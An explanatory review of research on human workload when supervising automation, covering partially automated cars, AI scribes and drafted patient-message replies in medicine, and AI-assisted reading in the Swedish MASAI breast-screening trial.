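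In *Partially automated driving has higher workload than manual driving* (Kim, Revell and colleagues, 2023), eight people drove three cars with Level 2 systems on motorways and in towns. They rated their workload higher with partial automation than when driving manually, and higher in towns than on motorways. Less experienced drivers gave higher ratings than more experienced ones.

An earlier experiment by Banks and Stanton also found higher workload with automation, at 42 out of 100 compared with 27 for manual driving. Its 32 drivers each spent only nine minutes using a prototype that suggested when to overtake. Banks and Stanton thought the ratings might be high only because the drivers were new to the system.

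Familiarity would explain much of the disagreement. Tesla owners reported a large reduction in workload, novices in the same car reported none, and first-time users of an awkward prototype reported an increase. Heikoop's drivers are a partial exception. They were new to Autopilot and gave low workload ratings, but they had driven many powerful cars and already knew other driver assistance systems. Trust may also play a part, since drivers who do not trust the automation have more reason to watch it closely. Stapel's experienced drivers scored 85% on a questionnaire about trust in the automation, and the novices scored 68%.

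Experience with partial automation changes how drivers watch the road as well as how they feel. Solís-Marcos and colleagues tested owners and novices in a Volvo with partial automation while they did a visual task on a screen. The owners looked at the road for shorter periods than the novices. Drivers looked at the screen for longer with the automation on but made more mistakes on the task, which, like the Tesla result, counts against the assumption that automation leaves attention free for other work.

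### Watching for hazards in a simulator

The Tesla drivers used Autopilot for only ten minutes at a time, but a motorway journey can last hours. For *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Texas Tech University psychologists Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton had people sit in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watch for road hazards that the car could not detect.

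By the end, the drivers were spotting 30% fewer hazards than when they started, and they were also taking longer to react, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). They rated the workload as high and found the task stressful. These results closely resemble those of people who watch a screen for faulty parts.

In a follow-up with 60 drivers, the researchers varied the difficulty of monitoring by changing how often events occurred and how predictable their location was. Drivers had to distinguish vehicles that had stopped safely at junctions from those that had stopped dangerously, intruding into the driver's lane. They did worse when the monitoring was harder. Accuracy fell by 7% to 21% over the drive, Electronics360 reported. Greenlee told the radio station KTTZ that the task's high attentional demands caused the decline.

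The follow-up supports his explanation, but almost any theory would predict worse performance on a harder task. The simulated job may also have been more demanding than most motorway supervision, since drivers had to judge the position of one stopped vehicle after another, while on a quiet road they can go hours with nothing to judge.

Everyone in these experiments supervised, so the high ratings do not show that supervising was harder than driving. A third experiment by the same researchers, published in 2022, compared the two. Twenty-six people spent 40 minutes in the simulator, some driving by hand and others supervising. The two groups gave similar overall NASA-TLX scores, and the only reported difference was that driving by hand was more physically demanding. With so few people in each group, a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. Still, the result suggests that supervising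 can be hard work without being harder than driving.

Whether drivers miss a problem depends on how visible it is. In their 2016 experiments, de Winter and colleagues had 51 people drive simulators in which something went wrong about every three minutes. Sometimes a pedestrian or a dog walked into the road. At other times, the automation slowed the car for a red light and then switched off just before the junction, so the car would roll through unless the driver braked.

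Drivers reacted quickly to pedestrians, stop signs and braking cars, but they often failed to react when the automation stopped controlling the car at low speed. A pedestrian is easy to see, but the car looks much the same after the automation stops. Even with these failures, automation generally reduced effort and improved performance on a secondary task, though automated speed control was more frustrating than driving by hand.

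### What the combined evidence shows

*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) is a meta-analysis of 41 studies of partial automation, 19 on roads and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total. It leaves out cars that let the driver look away, which avoids the main problem with the 2014 review. Vasta and Biondi converted each result into a standardised change, which is the difference between two conditions relative to how much the results vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small change, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

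In the table below, a positive number means more of something with partial automation than by hand. The paper uses the opposite signs.

| Outcome | Change with partial automation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload, all measures | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.08 |
| Workload ratings | −0.23 | −0.49 to 0.04 |
| Physiological measures of workload | +0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| Behavioural measures of workload | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
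| Looking away from the road and mirrors | +0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
| Doing other activities | +0.28 | 0.05 to 0.51 |

Vasta and Biondi conclude that partial automation and driving by hand probably impose similar workloads. The overall interval is narrow enough to rule out even a small average change in either direction, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the average combines measures with differing results. Drivers' ratings tended to be lower with automation, though not significantly, while behavioural measures suggested a slightly higher load. If a driver feels less busy but reacts more slowly, the two results partly cancel out in the average.

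Nine of the ten behavioural results were reaction times on the detection-response task. Vasta and Biondi counted slower reactions as higher workload, but they also say that slower reactions can be a sign of low workload. If the second interpretation is right, the behavioural result would change sign and, like the ratings, show that automation lowers workload. The conclusion of "no difference" therefore depends partly on how to interpret slower reactions, which researchers have not resolved.

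The behavioural finding is weaker still because only two of the eight studies behind it showed a significant difference on their own, one of them Stapel's. Vasta and Biondi also found signs of publication bias in the workload data, so journals may have published striking results from small studies more readily than unremarkable ones.

Workload ratings varied widely between studies, which may partly depend on whether drivers had another task to do. When drivers did another task during both manual and automated driving, they rated their workload clearly lower with automation (−0.58, interval −0.85 to −0.31). When they had no other task, the ratings differed little (−0.06, interval −0.38 to 0.26). Partial automation therefore seems to lower workload mainly for drivers who are also doing something else, and not much for those who only supervise the car, as the rules require.

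Vasta and Biondi searched for studies published up to May 2024, so their averages do not include later road tests. Hands-free driving also needs its own comparison, because Stapel's drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel. A hands-free system removes this last physical task but still requires drivers to watch. Workload ratings could fall further with such a system even if watching took as much attention as before.

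### Whether slower reactions mean too much work or too little

Stapel and colleagues rejected underload as an explanation for their drivers' slower reaction times. The drivers did not report feeling sleepier with Autopilot, and their reactions did not get slower during the ride. The slowdown was also larger on the busy road, where boredom should have been less of a problem. Attentional capacity would have had to shrink by more than the demand of driving fell to explain the result, and they do not think the theory predicts this.

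The difference between the two roads could have been due to chance, which weakens the argument from the busy road. The argument from the steady reaction times is also weaker than it looks, because the rides were short and left little time for underload to develop.

Studies of longer drives give more support to underload. Biondi and colleagues had 71 people drive for about 160 minutes on real roads. Overall reaction times were similar with and without partial automation, but reactions slowed more quickly during the drive when people used automation. In a simulator study of 48 people, Zhang and colleagues found slower reactions with automation after 40 minutes, and a rise in the slow brain waves that often accompany drowsiness. In another simulator study, 58 people either drove or supervised the car for an hour. The supervisors reacted faster than the drivers in the first ten minutes, but not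 over the whole hour. Automation may have freed some mental capacity at first, and boredom or fatigue may then have removed the supervisors' advantage.

But the pattern is inconsistent. McDonnell and colleagues tested 30 drivers on the road and found that they reacted more slowly overall with automation, but became faster as the drive went on. That looks more like drivers getting used to an unfamiliar job.

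Brain responses are ambiguous in the same way. In *From Driver to Supervisor* (Figalová, Bieg and colleagues, 2023), researchers recorded the brain activity of 30 people on a test track as they heard unexpected sounds they were free to ignore. Responses were strongest when people drove by hand and weaker when the car drove, whether or not they had to supervise it. Supervision may have used up attention that would otherwise have gone to the sounds, or people may have withdrawn attention from their surroundings. The researchers leave the question open. Earlier experiments had found stronger responses in automated than in manual driving.

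A single comparison between driving and supervising cannot settle the dispute, because both explanations predict slower reactions. Researchers would have to change something that should help an overloaded driver and harm an underloaded one, or the reverse:

| Change to the test | If supervision overloads drivers | If supervision leaves them too little to do |
|---|---|---|
| Busier traffic | Automation slows reactions more | Automation slows reactions less |
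| First few minutes of the drive | Reactions are already slower | Reactions are normal or faster |
| An easy extra task that needs no looking | Reactions get slower | Reactions get faster |

The extra task would probably be the most informative of these. A longer drive alone would not separate depletion from boredom, since either could slow reactions late in the drive. Drivers would also have to do the extra task while driving by hand, to show how much it affects reactions without automation. The task would have to leave their hands and voice free when the tone sounds. Stapel's drivers reacted 240 ms more slowly while talking, so a conversation would hide any benefit unless the researchers measured reactions in the pauses or just afterwards.

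The detection-response task may interfere with such a test by reducing the underload it is supposed to detect. A tone every few seconds gives a bored driver something to do, and Stapel's drivers rated mental demand slightly higher with the tones than without them (37 versus 32 out of 100). Recording sleepiness, brain activity and missed hazards alongside reaction times would help show whether drivers who responded slowly were busy or drowsy.

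Both explanations may be correct on different roads. A driver who checks every movement of an unfamiliar system in dense traffic has a lot to do, while one who has followed a lorry for an hour has very little. Either could respond late when the car makes a mistake.

### What drivers do with the attention they save

The clearest result of the meta-analysis is that drivers spent more time looking away from the road with partial automation. Vasta and Biondi found no sign of publication bias in these studies. Some of the extra glances went to the instrument panel, which drivers have good reason to check when supervising the automation. But when Vasta and Biondi analyzed each area separately, they found that drivers also looked more at other places off the road (+0.40) and less at the road and mirrors (−0.62).

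The evidence that drivers take up other activities is weaker. The overall increase of 0.28 came largely from three simulator samples, where it was large (0.76). In the road studies it was only 0.11, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.29, which is compatible with no change. The difference makes sense if people are more careful when a mistake could kill them. Simulator studies may therefore exaggerate how much drivers use their phones on the road.

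Averages can hide differences between groups of drivers. Dunn and colleagues recorded two groups in their cars for at least a year. Drivers in a group of 30 were more likely to do things that took their eyes or hands off driving when partial automation was on, but drivers in a group of 120 were not. Noble and colleagues followed 19 drivers for up to a year and found no general increase in visual distractions, but with automation on, the drivers looked away more often and were more likely to browse on their phones. Reagan and colleagues found that drivers handled their phones more with automation on, but only in the later part of the drive.

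The length of each glance matters as much as the total. US government guidelines from 2013 treat a task on a device in the car as distracting if it requires single glances of more than two seconds, or more than 12 seconds of looking away in all. The distance a car covers during a glance is:

Distance = speed × time looking away

At 108 km/h, a car travels 60 metres during a two-second glance away from the road. A driver who steers by hand feels the car drift after a long glance and learns to keep glances short. With partial automation, the car usually stays in its lane, so the driver gets no such warning until the system makes a mistake.

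Researchers disagree about why drivers look away. Automation may free attention, which drivers then turn to whatever interests them. Vasta and Biondi suggest another explanation, that supervision is dull and drivers seek stimulation to keep demand at a comfortable level, much as people pick up a phone at a red light. If they are right, looking away is a response to underload, and telling drivers to concentrate would be less effective at stopping it.

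Drivers who look away supervise less and so have less to do, which affects the workload figures. Parasuraman's experiments with automated gauges raised the same problem. An experimenter was in the vehicle in all but one of the workload studies that Vasta and Biondi reviewed, so most of the evidence on workload comes from drivers who knew that someone was watching them supervise. The year-long recordings of glances and phone use, by contrast, come from everyday driving.

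## Doctors who check notes and messages drafted by AI

A doctor who uses AI to draft notes can read each draft after the visit and correct it before signing, whereas a driver supervising an automated car has to keep watching. Hospital software logs how long doctors spend on their notes, so researchers can check whether doctors save as much time as they feel they do.

### From the conversation to the signed note

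Doctors in the United States write up each visit in an electronic health record, which also holds test results, prescriptions and messages from patients. Before they had AI to help, primary care clinicians at five academic health systems spent about an hour in the record for every hour of appointments, and surgeons spent about 45 minutes, according to NEJM Clinician. Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues report in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (2026) that, for every 8 hours of appointments, the clinicians who later adopted AI had been spending about 2.7 hours on notes and about 3.5 hours working in the record outside their scheduled hours.

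The burden of documentation is more than the time it takes. *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology* also mentions the effort of writing, clumsy software, and the way documentation gets between doctor and patient during the appointment. Some doctors have a human scribe to take notes for them, but most hospitals cannot afford one for every doctor.

An ambient scribe is software that records the visit and drafts the note. *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026) describes how doctors use one at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The doctor asks everyone in the room for consent, then starts recording on a smartphone. The software transcribes the conversation, selects what belongs in the note and arranges it in sections. Medical Economics (2026) gives the example of a patient who mentions chest pain, talks about a grandchild's soccer game,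 and mentions shortness of breath five minutes later. The draft should leave out the soccer game and put the two symptoms together. The draft appears in the record soon after the recording ends, and the doctor reads, edits and signs it.

If the draft leaves out the patient's shortness of breath, the doctor has to notice that something is missing. This should be much easier a few minutes after hearing the patient mention it than in the evening, with a dozen drafts to check. The findings on vigilance may not apply here, because the doctor can reread a doubtful sentence and checking a note takes minutes, not hours.

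### Two randomised trials

Paul Lukac and colleagues at UCLA Health ran one of the first randomised trials of AI scribes, reported in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025). They assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, to a competing product, Nabla, or to their usual way of writing notes. The trial lasted from 4 November 2024 to 3 January 2025. The table compares each product's users with the usual-care group and gives 95% intervals in brackets.

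| Outcome | DAX | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Time writing notes | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) |
| Burnout and work environment (10 to 50, higher is better) | +2.83 (+1.28 to +4.37) | +2.69 (+1.14 to +4.23) |
| Task load (0 to 400) | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |
| Work exhaustion (0 to 4) | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |

Nabla's users saved time, but DAX's users had no measurable saving. The interval for DAX is still wide enough to allow for a saving of 9%. In the direct comparison in the study's preprint, *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, writing time fell by 7.8% more with Nabla than with DAX. The interval only just excluded zero, so the trial is weak evidence that one product is faster than the other.

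Even Nabla's saving was small in absolute terms. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that Nabla users cut their average writing time from 4 minutes 30 seconds a note to 3 minutes 49 seconds. The usual-care group also got faster, by 18 seconds. The difference between the groups is 23 seconds a note, or less than eight minutes over 20 notes. However, doctors used Nabla in only 29.5% of their visits. If the whole saving came from those visits, it was about 78 seconds per visit (23 ÷ 0.295).

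Users of both products felt better by similar amounts, and DAX's users reported at least as much relief as Nabla's even though they had saved little or no writing time. The task-load score adds up four items based on the NASA-TLX, so a fall of 40 points averages 10 points on each 100-point item. These ratings were secondary outcomes, and two of the three intervals for Nabla just include zero. The researchers want larger trials to confirm the ratings.

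Users of both products reported that the drafts "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies, most often omissions and wrong pronouns. The trial recorded one mild safety event.

Majid Afshar and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin used a different design in a trial that ran from August 2024 to March 2025. They gave a scribe made by the company Abridge to 66 physicians and other practitioners in three waves of 22, assigned at random. Those still waiting served as a comparison for those who had started. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* explains that the hospital could not have given the scribe to everyone at once anyway.

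Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that a combined score for exhaustion and feeling disengaged from other people fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale (interval 0.25 to 0.62). Professional fulfilment rose by 0.14 points, too little to count as a meaningful improvement. Practitioners spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on notes (interval about 10 to 33 minutes).

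Work outside working hours fell by half an hour a day, but the drop was no longer statistically significant when the researchers removed the top 3% of daily observations. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* reports a saving of 30 minutes a day on documentation, which matches the less reliable after-hours figure, not the figure for notes.

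### What happened at five health systems

Both trials were short, and UCLA recruited its physicians through emails and referrals from their managers. Rotenstein and colleagues studied five US academic health systems that introduced scribes between June 2023 and August 2025. Of the 8,581 clinicians in their sample, 1,809 received a scribe. At four of the systems, eligible clinicians chose whether to have one.

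People who choose a scribe may differ from those who don't, so the researchers compared how much each group changed:

Estimated effect = change among adopters − change among non-adopters

For every 8 hours of appointments, clinicians who adopted a scribe went from spending 2.68 hours on notes to 2.57, while non-adopters went from 2.55 to 2.66. The difference between these changes is 0.22 hours, or about 13 minutes. After adjusting for the number of visits, the month and differences between individuals, Rotenstein and colleagues put the saving at 16 minutes, or 10%. Comparing changes removes the effect of lasting differences between the groups, but the result would still be misleading if clinicians adopted a scribe just when their workload was about to change for another reason.

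Total time in the record fell by 13.4 minutes, or 3%. Time in the record outside working hours fell by 3.1 minutes, but the interval ranged from a fall of 6.8 minutes to a rise of 0.5. Some alternative analyses found a significant fall, so a small benefit outside working hours is possible. *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, which also had a comparison group, found no change in after-hours writing time per appointment.

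*Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* describes an early evaluation of 3,442 physicians whose time on notes fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes a visit after they started using a scribe. Over the same period, physicians without a scribe went from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes, so the reduction among scribe users was only 0.2 minutes larger.

Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved more time on notes, 27 minutes for every 8 hours of appointments, but even they had no significant change in work outside working hours. Rotenstein and colleagues report that only 32% of adopters used it this often, but they had no usage data for a quarter of adopters. Among those with data, the share was 43%. Savings on notes were also larger in primary care (27 minutes) than in surgical specialties (7 minutes).

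Adopters had about half a visit more per week than the comparison would predict. In the unadjusted figures, visits fell in both groups, but by less among adopters. None of the health systems required clinicians with a scribe to book extra patients. A clinician with 24 hours of appointments a week would save about 48 minutes on notes, and half of a 30-minute visit would take up 15 of them. So extra patients don't seem to have used up most of the saving, unlike the extra aircraft that managers might give to a controller with a conflict probe. The UCSF researchers warn that asking doctors to see more patients could cancel out any improvement in how they feel.

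Rotenstein and colleagues did not measure where the saved time went, but they think some of it may have gone to checking notes for accuracy, answering messages or reviewing test results.

### Why doctors can feel more relief than the logs record

Of the 252 UCSF physicians who answered a survey, 86.5% thought that the AI scribe had reduced their time on notes. Their logged time also fell, from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per hour of appointments, though there was no comparison group. But a physician's impression was not a reliable guide to how much time that physician had saved. A physician whose logged time had not changed had an estimated 31% chance of reporting that the scribe had significantly reduced it, and the chance was only 43% for one who had saved 20 minutes per hour of appointments.

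*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a pilot in a single medical group, found a similar gap. In the logs, frequent users saved 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or 68 minutes over a five-day week, while most physicians surveyed reported saving hours a week outside clinic. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because the survey included less frequent users, who would probably have saved less, and covered all their work in the medical record, not just notes.

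Doctors may simply be bad at estimating time. They may also be right that the work has become easier and wrong to describe the relief in minutes. Effort depends on both:

Total effort = minutes of work × average effort per minute

Suppose writing a note takes a doctor 5 minutes at an effort of 60 units a minute, and checking a draft takes 4.5 minutes at 40 units a minute. Checking takes 10% less time but 40% less total effort (180 units instead of 300). These units are invented, and no questionnaire measures effort precisely enough to multiply it by time, but the example shows how a small saving in time could come with a large sense of relief.

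Checking a draft probably takes less effort per minute than writing a note by hand, because the doctor only has to recognise whether the account is right rather than reconstruct the conversation from memory or shorthand. The UCSF researchers suggest that not having to remember everything could feel like it saves time even if it doesn't.

AI scribes can also reduce documentation during the visit. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, primary care providers saw simulated patients with and without a scribe. Documentation took up 36.3% of the visit without a scribe and 11.2% with one, including the time to review and edit the draft. Visits were not significantly shorter, so providers seem to have spent most of the saved time on the patient. Doctors with a scribe also don't have to listen and type at the same time. Physicians in the UCLA trial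 felt that the scribes helped them engage with patients.

Finishing records sooner may matter too. In *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, the median time from a visit to the completion of its record fell from 24.4 to 17.3 hours among scribe users and rose by 0.8 hours in the comparison group. The median time spent on the note fell by only half a minute. But doctors have to remember to finish incomplete notes, so finishing them about seven hours earlier could well be a relief.

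The workload ratings fit this explanation. In *Impact of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Cognitive Load*, 40 clinicians rated their work with and without Abridge on three scales of the NASA-TLX:

| Scale (0 to 100) | Without scribe | With scribe |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 75 | 40 |
| Mental demand | 74 | 38 |
| Time pressure | 72 | 40 |

The paper reports a 60.7% reduction in the total of the three scales, but a fall from 221 to 118 is 47%. Dividing the difference by the average of the two scores, instead of by the first score, gives the higher figure. The drop is still very large, and mental demand fell at least as much as time pressure.

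### Whether the relief is real

Doctors know whether they have a scribe, which could bias these ratings. Many volunteered because they hoped it would help, and those in the UCLA trial's usual-care group may have felt worse because they did not get one. DAX and Nabla users gave similar ratings even though only Nabla clearly saved time. Both products may have made writing less effortful, or both groups may have been pleased to get the scribe they signed up for.

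*The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, a study of several emergency departments, found that clinicians with an AI scribe typed fewer characters, completed their notes earlier and rated their workload lower. The first two measures don't rely on opinion, so they indicate that the scribe changed the work itself and not only how doctors felt about it. But a scribe is expected to reduce typing. The researchers suggest that some of the remaining work moves from writing to looking for subtle mistakes, and they want future studies to measure the two separately.

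Selective adoption is a more serious problem for surveys without a comparison group than for the trials, which assigned scribes at random. *Large Language Models in Surgery* cites a study of several hospitals in which the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% within 30 days. That study, *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, reports that only 272 of its 451 participants completed both surveys. If people who disliked the scribe were less likely to fill in the second survey, the true improvement would be smaller than reported.

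Doctors also choose the visits they use a scribe for. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes an emergency department where 10% of the scribe's users accounted for about 70% of the visits recorded with it. They tended to use it for less urgent cases and for patients who did not need an interpreter, so part of the time saved in such comparisons may come from the visits being easier.

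The relief does not seem to be a novelty effect that disappears within weeks. epocrates' *Use of ambient AI scribes linked to reduced clinician burnout, improved well-being* (2025) summarises surveys at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. Burnout fell by 21 percentage points after 42 days and by 22 points after 84 days. But 84 days is a short time, the surveys had no comparison group, and the pilot that saved 13.6 minutes a day found no significant change in burnout.

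*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found uncertain effects on burnout and documentation time. The range in which a new study's burnout result would probably fall included no effect. The combined result for documentation time was a small reduction, but the interval ran from a large reduction to a moderate increase.

This evidence and the randomised trials make it likely that scribes give many doctors some real relief, though less than the surveys suggest. Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author of Rotenstein's study, thinks the minutes saved are unlikely to fully explain this relief. In Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, she calls for research into how scribes change the way clinicians work.

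### Mistakes in the drafts and how well doctors check them

Doctors are responsible for the notes they sign, so a lighter workload is worthwhile only if they still catch the mistakes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports on 356 draft notes. Reviewers rated the severity of each problem from 1 to 5, where 4 or 5 meant the problem could seriously harm the patient if nobody corrected it.

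| Problem | Share of drafts | Share with a severity of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental omission | 18% | 2% |
| Invented content | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| Content included by accident | 9.3% | 1.4% |

About two-thirds of the drafts had no problems. At these rates, a doctor with 20 drafts a day would find invented content in two or three, but a seriously harmful invention only once every two days. Doctors would therefore see minor mistakes often enough to be reminded that the drafts need checking, but a hurried doctor could skip the check and usually miss nothing dangerous.

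Omissions are probably the hardest mistakes to catch, because nothing in the text looks wrong. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, all six products tested left something out at least once. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, researchers found six omissions in 50 AI drafts. Six physicians who wrote notes by hand also left out those items 58% of the time, so many of the missing details may not have mattered much.

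One of the 50 drafts also described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who edited the draft removed this, and the least experienced one left it in. One case is far too few to estimate how often doctors catch invented details, but it suggests that checking a draft depends on knowing what should be in it.

Editing takes time too, and whether an AI scribe saves time depends on what it replaces. In one emergency department, physicians seeing adult patients spent 4.3 minutes in the notes section with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human scribe, according to *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*. They also wrote more of the note themselves when using the AI scribe. A hospital that replaced human scribes with software could therefore give its doctors more work, even though the same software would save time for a doctor who had been writing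 alone.

It is harder to establish whether doctors check less carefully as they get used to a scribe. In a 2026 survey, *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, clinicians who regularly used generative AI for documentation said they verified about 70% of the content on average, although most had seen it make clinically relevant errors. Those who trusted the tools more checked less, and those who had come across more errors checked more. This resembles the complacency that Parasuraman and colleagues found with automated gauges, but experienced users may also be sensibly skimming the passages that are usually right and concentrating on the risky ones. The study surveyed clinicians only once, so it cannot show whether anyone's checking had declined.

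The UCSF researchers expect editing to take less time as the tools improve and physicians come to trust them. If it does, time logs won't show whether the drafts have become more accurate or doctors have stopped reading them closely. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* calls clinician oversight a fragile safeguard because making doctors formally responsible for a note does not ensure that they can spot what is wrong with it.

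### Drafted replies to patients' messages

AI can also draft replies to the messages that patients send through a hospital's website or app. Because the doctor has not just spoken with the patient, they have to read both the message and the draft, and may have to look up the patient's medication or test results. Reviewing a draft can therefore take nearly as much work as writing a reply.

The first results came in 2024 with GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. In *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave drafts to 162 clinicians at Stanford, who used them for about 20% of their replies on average. The time they spent reading and writing did not change, but their ratings of task load and exhaustion fell significantly. That relief is somewhat surprising given how few of the drafts they used. The clinicians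 also knew they were trying a new tool, which may have affected their ratings, and only 73 of them answered the survey.

A second study from that year, by Tai-Seale and colleagues, was less favourable. It examined 10,679 replies by primary care physicians, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025). With access to drafts, physicians spent more time reading and their replies were longer, while the time they spent replying stayed the same.

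*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) analysed 919 replies that 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital sent between March and June 2024. For each message, the clinician saw a draft and chose whether to start from it or from a blank page. The table shows how clinicians spent their time. It gives medians, so the columns don't add up exactly.

| How the clinician replied | Replies | Time before starting | Time writing | Total |
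|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a blank page | 390 | 34 s | 88 s | 157 s |
| From a draft, with at least a 10% match to the final reply | 227 | 53 s | 74 s | 153 s |
| From a draft, with less than a 10% match | 302 | 54 s | 100 s | 171 s |

When the draft was useful, clinicians spent 14 fewer seconds writing but 19 more seconds before they started, so the total hardly changed. More often, they started from the draft and then replaced nearly all of it, which seems to have been slower than starting from a blank page. The comparison is not entirely fair, because clinicians may have used drafts for different kinds of message. Replies based on useful drafts were also longer (54 words rather than 34), so patients received more text for about the same amount of clinician time. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suggest that starting from a draft may take less mental effort, but they did not measure this.

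Later work has found much the same. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, published in 2026, covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In real clinics, few clinicians used the drafts, and nearly all drafts needed editing. Time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened.

In July 2026, researchers at Dartmouth reported on more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports that the AI's drafts often missed the clinical context. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* adds that they were frequently too long, left out follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. The researchers compared AI replies with what physicians would write.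 This is only indirect evidence about workload, because a busy doctor may accept a reply worded quite differently from their own.

A 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors catch mistakes in AI-drafted replies. Twenty primary care physicians each handled 18 messages with AI drafts, four of which contained errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one physician corrected all four. They sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to epocrates.

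Yet 80% of the same physicians agreed that the drafts reduced their cognitive workload, and 90% found them trustworthy. Some of the relief could come from skipping checks, since a physician who accepts a draft without opening the patient's record has less to do. Doctors also make mistakes in messages they write themselves, and the simulation had no group that wrote replies unaided, so it cannot show whether patients would receive more errors with the drafts than without them.

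## Breast screening in which AI decides how many readers a scan needs

In breast screening, AI can decide that a scan does not need a second doctor to read it. This removes work instead of turning it into checking, whereas a doctor who uses an AI scribe still has to read every draft.

### Double reading and the Swedish trial

Screening programmes regularly invite women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each one. If a scan is hard to judge, two radiologists decide together at a consensus meeting whether to recall the woman for tests. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. That is roughly one extra cancer for every 2,300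 second readings, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

Lång and colleagues ran the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in south-west Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. The AI gave each scan in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

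Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists turned on after first reading the scan without them. The researchers told radiologists to recall women whose scans were in the top 1% for risk unless the AI was obviously wrong.

### From scans to readings saved

MASAI counted a consensus meeting as extra readings, so one can work out the total for each group:

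Readings = scans + second readings + 2 × consensus meetings

The figures for the whole trial come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*:

| | Double reading | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Second readings | 52,872 | 4,168 |
| Readings at consensus meetings | 3,916 | 4,046 |
| Total by this formula | 109,660 | 61,257 |
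| Total in the paper | 109,692 | 61,248 |

The 4,168 second readings with AI were of 3,800 scans that scored 10 and 368 that the software failed to score. The paper's totals give a 44.2% reduction in readings, almost the same as the 44.3% in the 2023 report on the first 80,000 women. A design that keeps one reader for every scan cannot reduce readings much further, because removing every second reading would cut the total by only about half. Consensus meetings did not become less frequent.

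The screening results were at least as good with AI:

| Outcome | Double reading | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 765 | 772 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 73.8% | 80.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. They are the most important test of whether one reader is enough, because a cancer that a single radiologist overlooks may later be diagnosed as an interval cancer. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report that the rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate with double reading, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial narrowly ruled out an increase of more than 20%, as it had set out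 to do, but did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

The 16 radiologists, most of them experienced, read all the scans at one unit, using one AI product and one make of mammography machine, so other programmes may get different results. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Some of these might never have caused harm.

### Removing a reading instead of watching a machine

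In MASAI, the AI scored the scans before anyone opened them, and nobody monitored it as it ran. The radiologists read mammograms at their own pace, as they always had. Most scans needed only one radiologist's reading instead of two, a reduction in work that a driver supervising a car doesn't get.

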